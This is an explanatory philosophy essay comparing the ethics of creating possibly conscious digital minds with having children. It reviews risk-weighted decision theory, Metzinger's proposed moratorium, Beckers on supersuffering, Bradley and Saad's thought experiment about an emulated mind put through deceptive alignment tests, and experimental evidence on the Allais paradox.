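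Under the expected value rule, the Happy Future Fund is by far the best choice. A donation to it adds about a billion units of expected value, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of happiness. But for a donor who uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p^1.5, or a more cautious function of the same form, the Quiet End Foundation is best and the Happy Future Fund is worst. A donor with r(p) = p^1.5 is not unusually timid. They would prefer a guarantee of seeing 36 new species of bird to a coin flip between 100 and none, but would take the coin flip over a guarantee of 35.

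The ranking reverses mainly because the formula gives so little weight to a small chance of a wonderful future. With r(p) = p^1.5, the weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The weight of the miserable future rises only from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million, but it is now nearly five times the weight of the happy one. With r(p) = p², it is 2,000 times as large. The person in our earlier example who could have a child but not create a digital mind would therefore have to prefer the Quiet End Foundation. Under their risk function, a 95% chance of a good life keeps most of its weight, while a 1-in-100,000 chance of a wonderful future loses almost all of it.

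For these risk functions, the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. It is less secure if the charities also spend money on improving any surviving future. With r(p) = p^1.5, the Happy Future Fund then soon overtakes its rival, but with r(p) = p², the improvement would have to be very large. The result can also fail if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more valuable and nothing comparable makes the miserable one worse. With r(p) = p^1.5, it fails if they multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5.

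Pettigrew considers whether counting digital minds would help the longtermist. If counting them multiplies the value of every future by the same amount, his argument is unaffected. If digital minds would exist in large numbers only in the longer futures, the happy future becomes better, the miserable one becomes worse, and the case for the Quiet End Foundation gets stronger. He also worries that humans might neglect the suffering of artificial minds as they now neglect that of factory-farmed animals. Average human well-being has risen over the past few centuries, but the average well-being of livestock has plummeted as their numbers have grown.

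A second argument extends the conclusion to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew adapts Buchak's principle that we should lean towards caution when choosing for other people. He describes a climber who leads a group of eight and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a fall would seriously injure them all. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so a donor choosing for them may have to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

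He does not offer any of this as advice, and he says he hopes the paper will not change where anyone gives their money. He expects many readers to take the conclusion as a refutation of the longtermist's values, or of the view that we should judge acts by their consequences, but he leaves open what we should infer from it.

### Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's objections

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, first question whether we need to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If a person's attitude is just their own judgement about how to pursue their goals, a stranger has little reason to follow it. If it reflects what is good for that person, following it can conflict with impartiality. The paper describes two policies that have the same chances of producing the same pattern of benefits and differ only in who gets which benefit. Two people with attitudes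 that Buchak's theory allows would both prefer the first policy, yet an impartial policymaker should be indifferent.

They also have a simpler explanation of why the climber should turn back, which is that people should not impose significant risks of harm on others without consent. This would explain why we may give someone a raffle ticket worth as much as a cash gift without finding out how they feel about risk. But it does not distinguish children from digital minds, since neither can consent to being created.

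Their next objection concerns choices that affect who will exist. Suppose you could have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or have a different child later who would certainly have a satisfactory one. The earlier child would grow up to be cautious, and the later one would grow up to love risk. If you adopt the attitude of whichever child you have, you should have had the other, because a cautious person would choose the safe life and a risk-lover would choose the gamble. A developer who could decide how cautious a digital mind would be might face the same problem.

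This objection undermines Pettigrew's argument about choosing on behalf of future people, but it does not affect donors who are cautious because of their own attitude to risk. In response to these donors, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh deny that working for extinction is the best way to avoid a miserable future. Working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming may be more effective. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

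Trying to cause extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that everyone would voluntarily stop having children, so the realistic methods would involve things like climate catastrophe, weapons for a great-power war, or dangerous AI. Any of these might leave survivors in a much worse world. This is a strong objection to acting on Pettigrew's conclusion, but a weaker defence of the cautious rule, because the rule would still favour a quiet, painless extinction over the status quo if someone could bring it about. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were our options, but they deny that those are our options.

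They also find that risk aversion can lead to strange conclusions about waiting. Suppose that civilisations on Earth and another planet will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. A utopia is worth +100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on a single planet scores −2, so an empty planet would be better. Humanity can end itself now, or wait and end itself later, after an even chance of gaining technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet. Ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might stop a second gamble that is also unacceptable under the same rule. Waiting scores lower because the chance of leaving both planets empty adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

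### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting the rule

Häyry is consistent, and so is Pettigrew's cautious donor, but their consistency commits them to conclusions that most people find unacceptable. If everyone followed Häyry's original argument, humanity would die out. Critics often treat this as a refutation, but Häyry replies that it doesn't move antinatalists who welcome extinction, because it only repeats what they already believe. Someone who is sure that a future for humanity is worth some risk of terrible lives has a good reason to reject maximin, but then needs a different argument against creating digital minds.

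A milder rule that applies everywhere is easier to accept, since it can allow most births and still forbid digital minds with much worse prospects. Pettigrew's example shows that even this rule may have disturbing implications when the stakes are enormous. But his conclusion also depends on adding up the happiness and suffering of everyone who might live over the next billion years. A cautious person could reject that way of valuing the future and remain just as cautious, although they would have to value futures full of digital minds by the same method as futures full of humans.

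Antinatalists also have to decide which minds their view covers. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), Häyry asks whether a policy of no births should apply only to humans or sentient beings, or extend to all organic life and "perhaps even to machine consciousness". If having a child is wrong because its life might be terrible, an antinatalist who welcomed digital minds would need to explain why the same risk was acceptable for them.

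## The case for special caution about digital minds

Some people object to creating digital minds without objecting to births. The essay *Digital Antinatalism* uses its title to name the view that creating sentient machines is wrong, and describes this view as compatible with accepting human reproduction. It describes the difference from broader antinatalism as one of degree, since both views are about risk and harm. This raises the question of how bad the risk must be before creating a mind becomes wrong. The essay draws on the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide ban on attempts to build conscious machines.

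### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. In *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018), he had urged the European Union to ban such research on its territory. He fears what he calls an explosion of negative phenomenology, meaning a vast increase in experiences that the beings having them would avoid if they could.

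Metzinger argues that we cannot calculate the risk of such an explosion because we have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that would cover machines as well as animals. He holds that it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude, so the research should stop until we understand more.

Metzinger's position is not maximin, because he considers the size of the possible harm and would allow people to risk increasing the total amount of suffering if they had very good reasons. But he gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, which makes such reasons harder to find. A further question is whether ignorance of the odds can justify this much caution. It also arises for people who have no special worry about machines.

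The ban would also be limited in scope and perhaps in length. In Sentience Institute's 2022 interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development*, Metzinger says that it would not stop machine learning in general, and that nobody could forbid well-meaning researchers from creating consciousness by accident. He would withhold funding from projects that aim to create conscious machines or knowingly risk doing so, and spend more on studying consciousness. The ban could end as early as 2030 if this research produced good criteria, for example by identifying something that consciousness requires and showing that a whole class of machines lacks it.

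Metzinger proposes four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a state as its own.
- It can have states that it wants to end.
- It experiences these states as simply real and cannot distance itself from them, because it doesn't notice that its own mind is representing them.

If engineers could reliably block one of Metzinger's four conditions for suffering other than consciousness, they could build a conscious machine that never suffers. Even maximin would permit creating it, because its worst possible life would be no worse than non-existence. Parents cannot rule out suffering for a child in this way. Metzinger offers the conditions only as a first working concept, and he warns that the research needed to test them might produce the first artificial suffering. Still, his caution depends on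 what we know, and with better knowledge, creating a digital mind could become easier to justify than having a child.

Metzinger has more recently put less emphasis on incalculability. In *Applied ethics* (2025), he says that rational people should take a risk into account whenever its probability is above some negligible level. He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that this level is far below 0.1%, and that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is far above 0.1%. He concludes that the situation calls for "exceptional caution and humility". In the article, he does not repeat his call for a ban until 2050, and he says the most immediate danger is that many people will come to believe that machines are conscious when they very probably are not.

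The two positions are compatible, since a minimum probability that some machine will be conscious does not establish how likely mass suffering is. But the 2025 principle gives less support to special treatment for digital minds. It requires us to take non-negligible risks into account, but it does not require us to avoid them. Prospective parents can take into account the risk that their child will have a terrible life and still decide to have the child.

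### How selective Metzinger is

Metzinger is concerned about suffering in animals as well as machines. He thinks one explosion of suffering has already happened, through the evolution of animals with complex nervous systems, and he wants to prevent a second. In the Sentience Institute interview, he says existing animal suffering "has priority" over the artificial kind because it is happening now. He also wants people to err on the side of caution when they don't know which animals can suffer.

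His view of human life is also bleak. Metzinger uses the term "Schopenhauerian self-model", after the pessimist philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, for a way of representing oneself that produces more suffering than joy over a lifetime. He assumes that almost all conscious human beings have one. This assumption rules out the most common defence of having children, which Beckers also uses, that most people have lives worth living. If a child will almost certainly suffer more than it enjoys, and only suffering and joy count, the expected value rule forbids having it, without any appeal to the worst case, unless other people benefit enough.

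Metzinger comes closest to drawing this conclusion in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). He imagines a superintelligent and entirely benevolent machine that studies life on Earth and decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings here. He offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. He allows that its premise about how much we suffer might be false, or that meditation, new drugs or brain technology might one day make it false for humans. But he asks how we would argue against the machine, and suspects that we would reject even good arguments because of "existence bias", a deep urge to go on existing whether or not it is good for us.

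He describes antinatalism in this essay without endorsing it, and repeats his call for a moratorium on conscious machines. His reasons for worrying about suffering therefore apply to children and animals too, but he proposes to ban only conscious machines.

Some of this gap may be tactical. Michael Dello-Iacovo, who conducted the Sentience Institute interview, suggests that it may be easier to prevent artificial suffering before it begins than to end factory farming, which people are already used to. Metzinger calls this a very good point. This difference explains why a campaigner might start with machines, but it doesn't show that having children is permissible.

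Metzinger also stresses that at most a few million people, such as researchers and regulators, would be responsible for what could be a far larger number of machines. No couple deciding whether to have a child has that much influence, so the possible scale of the harm gives him a reason to treat the two choices differently. But he thinks machines might lack existence bias and the fear of death, which he considers deep causes of human suffering. On his assumptions, a child's life will probably contain more suffering than joy, while a digital mind's life is unknown and could be better or far worse. To forbid only the creation of digital minds, he has to give more weight to the unknown and possibly enormous harm than to the familiar one.

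### Beckers's safe alternative

Beckers answers the charge of inconsistency. The 2017 version of the argument concerns "supersuffering", suffering by a single AI that exceeds the suffering of all living humans combined. Beckers describes ways this could happen without claiming that it is likely. A very fast mind could experience years of pain in a few seconds. Engineers might simulate a million injuries to check that an AI responds properly to pain, and a simple programming error might make each one a thousand times more painful than intended.

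Beckers then considers the objection that everything humanity does might one day cause extreme suffering, yet we find this acceptable. Beckers replies that people are responsible for an outcome if they knew their act might cause it and knew of an alternative that certainly would not. On this view, we would be responsible for an AI's supersuffering, because never trying to build an AI would certainly not cause one to suffer. We are not responsible for extreme human suffering in the distant future, because whatever else we do today might lead to it.

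Having children does not fit this contrast. A couple who conceive a child know that it might suffer terribly and that not conceiving it would certainly prevent this, so by Beckers's own principle they are responsible if it happens. The same is true of humanity as a whole, since no humans would be left to suffer two centuries from now if nobody had another child. At least one policy therefore does rule out human suffering in the long run. As described earlier, Beckers also gives a version of the argument in which the safe alternative must be morally acceptable, and classes universal childlessness as unacceptable, but the 2017 principle has no such condition.

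The contrast appears because Beckers describes the bad outcome differently in the two cases. For AI, the outcome is suffering by an AI, which can't happen if nobody builds one. For ordinary acts, it is extreme suffering by any human, which almost anything might cause. If we use the same description for both choices, the difference disappears:

| Outcome to be avoided | Does building no AI guarantee this? | Does having no child guarantee this? |
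|---|---|---|
| The new mind suffers terribly | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone at all suffers terribly | No, because the AI might have prevented a disaster | No, because the child might have prevented a disaster |

Beckers could reply that the outcome to avoid is supersuffering, whoever experiences it. Presumably no single human could suffer more than all living humans combined, so having children would be safe by this standard as long as nobody built an AI. The same standard applies to having children and to building an AI, and it does distinguish them. But the argument would then depend on how severe the suffering could be rather than on whether a safe alternative exists. Beckers would also have to explain why a safe alternative matters only for suffering on that scale, since a child's life of agony is also well worth preventing.

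Being responsible, in Beckers's sense, means owing a justification if things go wrong, and it does not imply guilt. In Beckers's example, a doctor performs a fairly safe operation on a patient whose life is not in danger, and the patient dies through no fault of the doctor's. The doctor is responsible, but can justify the operation by comparing the small risk with the expected benefit. Parents and the developers of a digital mind could defend themselves in the same way.

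Beckers rejects the developers' defence by claiming that the probability of supersuffering multiplied by its size far exceeds the benefit humanity can expect from AI. This expected value argument needs more than a bare possibility of supersuffering. Suppose supersuffering counts as −10 billion and the expected benefit is worth 1 million. The claim is then false unless the probability is well above one in 10,000, but Beckers has argued only that it is above zero. Beckers says that anyone who rejects the claim would need an implausibly precise estimate of the probability. But anyone who accepts it also needs some reason to think the probability isn't far too small.

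### Blame and praise

An AI might also experience enormous pleasure, and Beckers assumes that this is roughly as likely as supersuffering. Beckers argues that the two possibilities do not cancel out, because people deserve more blame for causing suffering than praise for causing an equal amount of pleasure, and this gap widens as the amounts grow. Beckers concludes that humanity should not try to create an AI, because it should minimise its expected blame. Beckers accepts that a strict utilitarian, who gives suffering and pleasure equal weight, could reject this reasoning.

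Beckers supports the premise with the example of a button that has a 50% chance of breaking a random person's leg and a 50% chance of healing someone's broken leg. Pressing it seems clearly immoral. Beckers also thinks almost everyone would find it immoral to bet on a coin flip that decides whether your best friend becomes extremely rich or stays poor for life, even if the odds slightly favoured wealth.

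These judgements are plausible, but they may have a simpler explanation. The button risks injuring one person to help another, and neither has agreed to it. In the bet, the same person stands to gain or lose, but you could have asked your friend first. A rule against gambling with other people's lives without their consent would cover both cases, even if blame and praise were otherwise equal. But like the consent rule that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest, it would not distinguish creating digital minds from having children.

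The premise about blame does not obviously separate creating digital minds from having children either. If we should minimise blame and ignore praise, we should never have children, since people who create nobody can't be to blame for how a child's life goes. Beckers presumably means that praise can offset blame, because otherwise the AI's chance of enjoying great pleasure would not matter.

The result then depends on how quickly blame grows with the amount at stake. Suppose a child and a digital mind each have a 0.95 chance of a good life. The child's life is worth +100 if good and −100 if bad, and the digital mind's is worth +10,000 or −10,000. If blame is always three times as great as praise for the same amount, the child scores 95 − 15 = +80 and the digital mind scores 9,500 − 1,500 = +8,000, so creating either is permissible. Now suppose blame is twice as great as praise for an amount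 of 100, but 101 times as great for an amount of 10,000. The child then scores 95 − 10 = +85, and the digital mind scores 9,500 − 50,500 = −41,000.

Both versions fit Beckers's premise, because the gap between blame and praise widens in each. Only the steeper one permits creating the child and forbids creating the digital mind. It is a single rule for everyone, so a person who holds it is consistent. But they need a reason to think blame rises so steeply, and the examples about broken legs and poor friends do not provide one, because the stakes in them are ordinary.

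Beckers's conclusion is also about humanity as a whole and does not require individual researchers to stop. If others will build AI anyway, a conscientious researcher who leaves the field only gives up their influence over how it happens. Beckers therefore concludes that people should either stay out of the work or give priority to preventing supersuffering. Unlike a researcher who resigns, a couple who decide not to have a child can be certain of preventing the suffering they are worried about, because nobody else will have that child.

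### How people would treat digital minds

Another case for special caution relies on a prediction about what the creators of digital minds would do to them. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind wants to sell her labour, but first it has to make sure she is safe.

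Its engineers therefore put Emma in simulated worlds and trick her into believing she has escaped. When she makes choices they don't like, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They induce stress or fear to discourage unwanted thoughts, and put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals stay the same. They also delete many copies of her. By the time OpenMind releases her for general use, her many copies have together been through about ten billion years of experienced time in the last stage of testing alone.

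Bradley and Saad use Emma to illustrate ten kinds of wrong, including destruction, deception, confinement and exploitation, not to forecast how a typical digital mind would live. They argue that developers would have to avoid or justify all ten, which would be difficult even for a well-meaning company. Many of the wrongs come from alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match human values. For example, the engineers can't find out what Emma would do after her release unless she sometimes believes she has already been released.

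Bradley and Saad contrast this with having children. Prospective parents may plan to love their child and promote its happiness for the child's own sake. OpenMind creates Emma for what she can do, and can foresee harming her in ways that are not mainly for her benefit. Raising children is also an important part of a worthwhile life for many people, whereas a company has no life to enrich. They conclude that someone can condemn what OpenMind does without any sympathy for antinatalism.

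This argument needs no special attitude to risk. Suppose a digital mind has a 0.95 chance of a good life if its creators care for it as good parents would, but only a 0.4 chance if they treat it as a product. With good and bad lives worth +100 and −100, its expected value is +90 in the first case and −20 in the second. The expected value rule then forbids creating it if the chance that its creators will treat it as a product is above about 82%. For the cautious person with r(p) = p², the limit is about 44%. Either rule, when applied to having children, can still permit most births, because few parents treat their children as products.

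The argument also applies equally to children and digital minds who would be treated the same way. Nearly everyone would condemn a couple who planned to conceive a child in order to rent out its labour, keep it locked up and alter its memories. Most of the objections to creating Emma would not apply to a digital mind that had devoted guardians, legal rights and the freedom to leave.

OpenMind might reply that it could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since many shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also deny that the pleasure would excuse the company. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, they point out that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her later. On this view, OpenMind can wrong Emma even if her life is worth living, just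 as parents can wrong a child who is happy on the whole. Pleasure for the later copies also wouldn't make up for what happened to the ones the company deleted.

It is uncertain how likely such treatment is, because nobody has yet owned a being that they knew to be a digital mind. Like Pettigrew, *Digital Antinatalism* points to factory farming as a warning, and it suggests that people may find it even harder to empathise with machines than with animals. Metzinger adds that companies might build suffering into AI systems if it made the systems learn faster. He also observes that no country's political process represents the interests of future conscious machines. That could change. Bradley and Saad say a global moratorium may be unrealistic, and they suggest legal protections and a tax on mistreatment as possible alternatives.

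The argument still has force even if Emma is probably not conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests like a human's below 1%. If her interests are weighted by a probability of 1%, as Dung's approach would have it, the ten billion years of testing would count as much as 100 million years imposed on beings who were certainly conscious. Bradley and Saad add that nobody would let an airline or a drinks manufacturer expose people to a 1% risk of serious harm. They are asking for digital minds to get the protection that people already expect for themselves.

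According to *Digital Antinatalism*, some antinatalists may oppose creating even a flourishing AI, because someone could one day gain control of it and abuse it. But the same could happen to a happy child. Anyone who accepts this risk for children but not for digital minds has to show that the abuse would be more likely for digital minds, or worse.

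## What the Allais choices show about rational risk aversion

People who are moderately cautious about digital minds, but don't follow maximin, need a rule like Buchak's to be rational. The best-known evidence for it comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Many people choose in a way that the expected value rule does not allow, and see nothing wrong with their choices.

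### The four gambles

Allais stated his prizes in francs, but later experimenters usually offer imaginary dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

When people choose between A and B, and separately between C and D, they commonly choose A and D. Buchak explains the reasoning through an imaginary chooser called Maurice. He may well win nothing with either C or D, and his chances of winning are nearly the same, so he chooses D for its bigger prize. He chooses A over B because A guarantees him a million, and he doesn't think B's chance of five million makes up for the risk of getting nothing.

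The expected value rule can allow for some caution, because a second million may be worth less to Maurice than the first. Suppose getting nothing is worth 0 to him, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth x. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.89 + 0.1x, so he should prefer A only if x is below 1.1. C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.1x, so he should prefer D only if x is above 1.1. No value of x fits both preferences.

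Buchak's rule can fit them, because it applies a risk function to the probabilities. With r(p) = p² and x = 2, the four gambles score as follows:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

A beats B and D beats C, and both results hold for any x between 1.21 and 2.99. If Maurice valued every dollar equally, x would be 5 and B would score 1.0201, so he would take B. This risk function therefore explains his choices only if extra money is also worth less to him the more he has.

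Choosing A over B lowers the chance of getting nothing by one percentage point, as does choosing C over D. The expected value rule gives that reduction the same weight in both cases, but risk-averse people, in Buchak's phrase, prefer to "get to certainty". With r(p) = p², raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021.

### How often people choose this way

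Experiments give mixed support to Buchak's claim that most people share Maurice's preferences. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko re-analyse 83 experiments with 9,152 observations. More than half of the participants chose both A and D in only seven of those experiments, and the highest share was 63%. In most of the 83, the majority made choices that the expected value rule allows.

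The share of people who choose A and D depends heavily on the stakes. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested this on a representative sample of the Dutch population. With imaginary prizes in the millions, 34% chose A and D, but with real prizes of up to about $28, only 19% did. Among students in their laboratory, the figures were 29% and 7%.

People's choices also depend on how the gambles are presented. When John Conlisk described the standard gambles to 236 people, 44% chose A and D, and 7% chose the opposite, B and C. When he presented the gambles to another 212 people in three steps, with the same imaginary millions, only 11% chose A and D, while 17% chose B and C. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the gambles as simple lists of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raises the share choosing A and D by about 13 percentage points.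 *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports that the pattern disappears when experimenters split an outcome into separate branches, for example by listing the certain million as an 89%, a 10% and a 1% chance of a million.

Some experiments produce the opposite pattern. In one by Aurélien Baillon and others, with a top prize of about $23, 56% of participants took the gamble when the alternative was certain and chose the safer option when it was not. The gamble had a 20% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing, whereas Allais made the top prize ten times as likely as nothing. A risk function like p², which gives more weight to each further increase in probability, cannot produce these choices. Anyone who thinks a pattern must be rational because it is common would have to call this one rational too.

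How common the Allais choices are is therefore weak evidence about whether they are rational. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, says that a mismatch between the standard theory and what people do may not matter for a theory of how they should choose. Allais might have agreed, since according to Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, he presented the choices as an argument about "the rational man", not as a prediction of how most people would answer. A reader who finds A and D sensible on reflection has a reason to doubt the expected value rule, even if few others agree.

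### Buchak's defence of the choices

Buchak argues that a rational person chooses suitable means to their ends. To do this, they have to judge how much they value each end and how likely each act is to achieve it. She thinks they must also decide whether to give priority to a guarantee of something fairly good or to a small chance of something wonderful.

The expected value rule requires everyone to choose the option with the highest average, however widely its outcomes are spread. Buchak sees no more reason for rationality to require one attitude to the spread than to require everyone to want the same things. In her theory, the risk function describes how a person goes about getting what they want. It is neither a belief that things will go badly nor a desire to avoid risk.

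A defender of expected value might reply that caution about money only shows that extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot. Buchak answers with a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor they were. If they follow the expected value rule and their caution comes only from the declining value of money, they must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount. Many people would refuse the small bet, but almost nobody would refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip that could win them billions. Something other than the declining value of money must explain at least part of their caution.

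Rabin's result concerns how people actually choose, so it cannot show that their caution is rational. Buchak's case that it is rational depends on the third judgement being up to the individual. Zhao's argument about long series of choices, described earlier, is one attempt to show that it is not. Even if Buchak is right, she has shown only that caution is permissible. A person with r(p) = p would be just as rational, and could create the digital mind that the cautious person refuses to.

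### Whether the choices are mistakes

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, reversed one of his own Allais choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether other people would do the same. Participants were first asked whether they wanted decisions made for them according to various axioms, or principles of consistent choice. They said yes about 85% of the time, compared with about 10% for deliberately absurd principles. Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, and often violated axioms they had just accepted. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, participants changed their lottery choices in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

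In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the absurd principles had made the real ones look better. They left out the absurd principles and let everyone revise all their answers, whether or not they conflicted. About 70% of the clear violations were then intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the axiom.

Allais's choices violate branch independence, one of the four axioms in this experiment. Under this axiom, if two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it in both with another outcome should not change which gamble you prefer. Replacing an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Only 40% of participants wanted this axiom to determine their choices, and significantly more of them violated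 it intentionally than by mistake.

It is therefore hard to dismiss all such choices as slips, but the results do not directly support Buchak either. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries in which violating an axiom could help people avoid regret about what the other lottery would have paid, and Buchak's formula does not account for such regret. Some participants also intentionally violated axioms that her theory accepts, such as transitivity of preferences. And people can persist in a mistake even after someone has explained it.

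### Describing the outcomes more fully

Another reply is that choosing A and D is rational and also consistent with the expected value rule. Winning nothing with B means having given up a certain million, which may feel much worse than winning nothing with D. If so, the two are different outcomes and should have different values.

Suppose that $5 million is worth 1.2, an ordinary failure to win is worth 0, and winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed $1 million is worth −2. Then A is worth 1, B is worth 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.12. A now has a higher expected value than B, and D has a higher expected value than C. But the disappointment has to be severe. If $5 million is worth 2, as in the earlier example, winning nothing with B must be worth less than −9 for A to have the higher expected value.

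Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Buchak explains Pettigrew's method in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Pettigrew treats each outcome as a pair made up of the prize and the gamble that produced it. He calculates how much the prize contributes to the gamble's score under Buchak's rule, then divides that contribution by the prize's probability to get a new value for the pair. Calculating expected value with these new values always gives the same score as her rule.

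Buchak admits that this solves a technical problem she had thought insoluble, but she objects that the new values make little sense. In the Allais gambles, with r(p) = p² and x = 2, the $1 million prize contributes 0.9701 to the score of B, so its new value is 0.9701 / 0.89 = 1.09. The $5 million prize contributes 0.02, so its new value is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, much less than that of the smaller prize. If we subtract 1 from each of the original values, which doesn't change any choice, the new values become 0 for the $1 million and 0.1 for the $5 million, so the order is reversed. The new values combine how much a person wants a prize with how they feel about risk, and Buchak thinks we understand people better if we keep the two separate.

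The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that several critics, including Buchak, also complain that redescribing outcomes without limit makes consistency too easy and the expected value rule trivial. John Broome proposes a limit, which is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz rejects this limit because he thinks a theory should also be able to describe someone who irrationally prefers one of two outcomes they should value equally.

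A person who is cautious only about digital minds could use the same device. They could call a digital mind's suffering a different outcome from a child's equally bad suffering, and give the digital mind's suffering a value of −10,000 instead of −100. The expected value rule would then support both of their verdicts. Under Broome's limit, they would first have to explain why it is rational to prefer one kind of suffering to the other, which is the question they were trying to avoid.

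Redescription is also less plausible when someone else bears the risk. The person who chose the gamble is the one who feels the disappointment of having given up a sure million. The fact that its creator could have built nothing doesn't make a suffering digital mind any worse off, and the same is true of a suffering child whose parents could have remained childless. The creator or the parents may feel guilty, but their guilt would usually matter much less than the suffering.

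### Whether the independence axiom still binds

A defender of the expected value rule may accept that the choices are deliberate and the descriptions complete, and still insist that they are irrational. The case for this is easiest to see if a lottery with 100 numbered tickets decides the outcome of every gamble:

| Gamble | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
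| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

If the winning ticket is one of the 89, A and B have the same outcome, and so do C and D. Only the other 11 tickets matter, and on those A is identical to C and B to D. By Savage's sure-thing principle, you should therefore choose either A and C or B and D. The independence axiom is a similar requirement for gambles with known probabilities. If you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with a third gamble in the same proportions.

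Buchak replies that a person may care about a gamble as a whole. In A, the 89 tickets are part of a guarantee that the person would lose by choosing B, whereas C offers no guarantee.

However, rejecting the principle can make people avoid free information. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² and x = 2 can get a small bonus, worth 0.001, by choosing B. B now scores 0.9911, so they still prefer A. Before they choose, someone offers to tell them whether the winning ticket is one of the 89. If it is, both gambles pay a million and B adds the bonus, so they will choose B. If it isn't, B gives them a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is worth about 1.65 to them, so they will again choose B. They know they will choose B whatever they hear, but they currently prefer A, so they may have to refuse the information to make sure they get A.

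Briggs uses a case like this against Buchak, adding a small payment for anyone who accepts the information. Taking the payment and then choosing A would leave the person better off, whichever ticket wins, than refusing the information. Buchak thinks a cautious person has two defences. They can make a plan at the start and stick to it, which gets them both the payment and A. Or they can regard their later self as a separate person whom they cannot control, in which case taking the payment and then choosing A was never an option. She compares this second situation to two people who each choose sensibly but end up with a result neither wanted.

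Both defences have drawbacks. One means sticking to the plan and choosing A even after learning something that makes B look better. The other means giving up money to stay ignorant. But cautious rules in general have these drawbacks, whether they are followed by a couple who would rather not have a genetic test before trying for a child or by a company that would rather not test its software for signs of suffering.

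Pettigrew also has an argument that does not rely on the axiom. It treats the value a person gives a gamble as an estimate of what the gamble will turn out to be worth. In Buchak's illustration, one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. The expected value rule values each bet at 50, while a cautious person with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected value rule and 6,250 for the cautious person, whose estimates are worse overall whatever happens. Buchak answers that the value a person gives a gamble is a judgement about how well it serves their aims, not a forecast. A cautious person also cares more about errors when the result is bad, so they have no reason to weight all errors equally. This is a fair answer, but it assumes the attitude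 to risk that Pettigrew is questioning.

### What follows for digital minds and children

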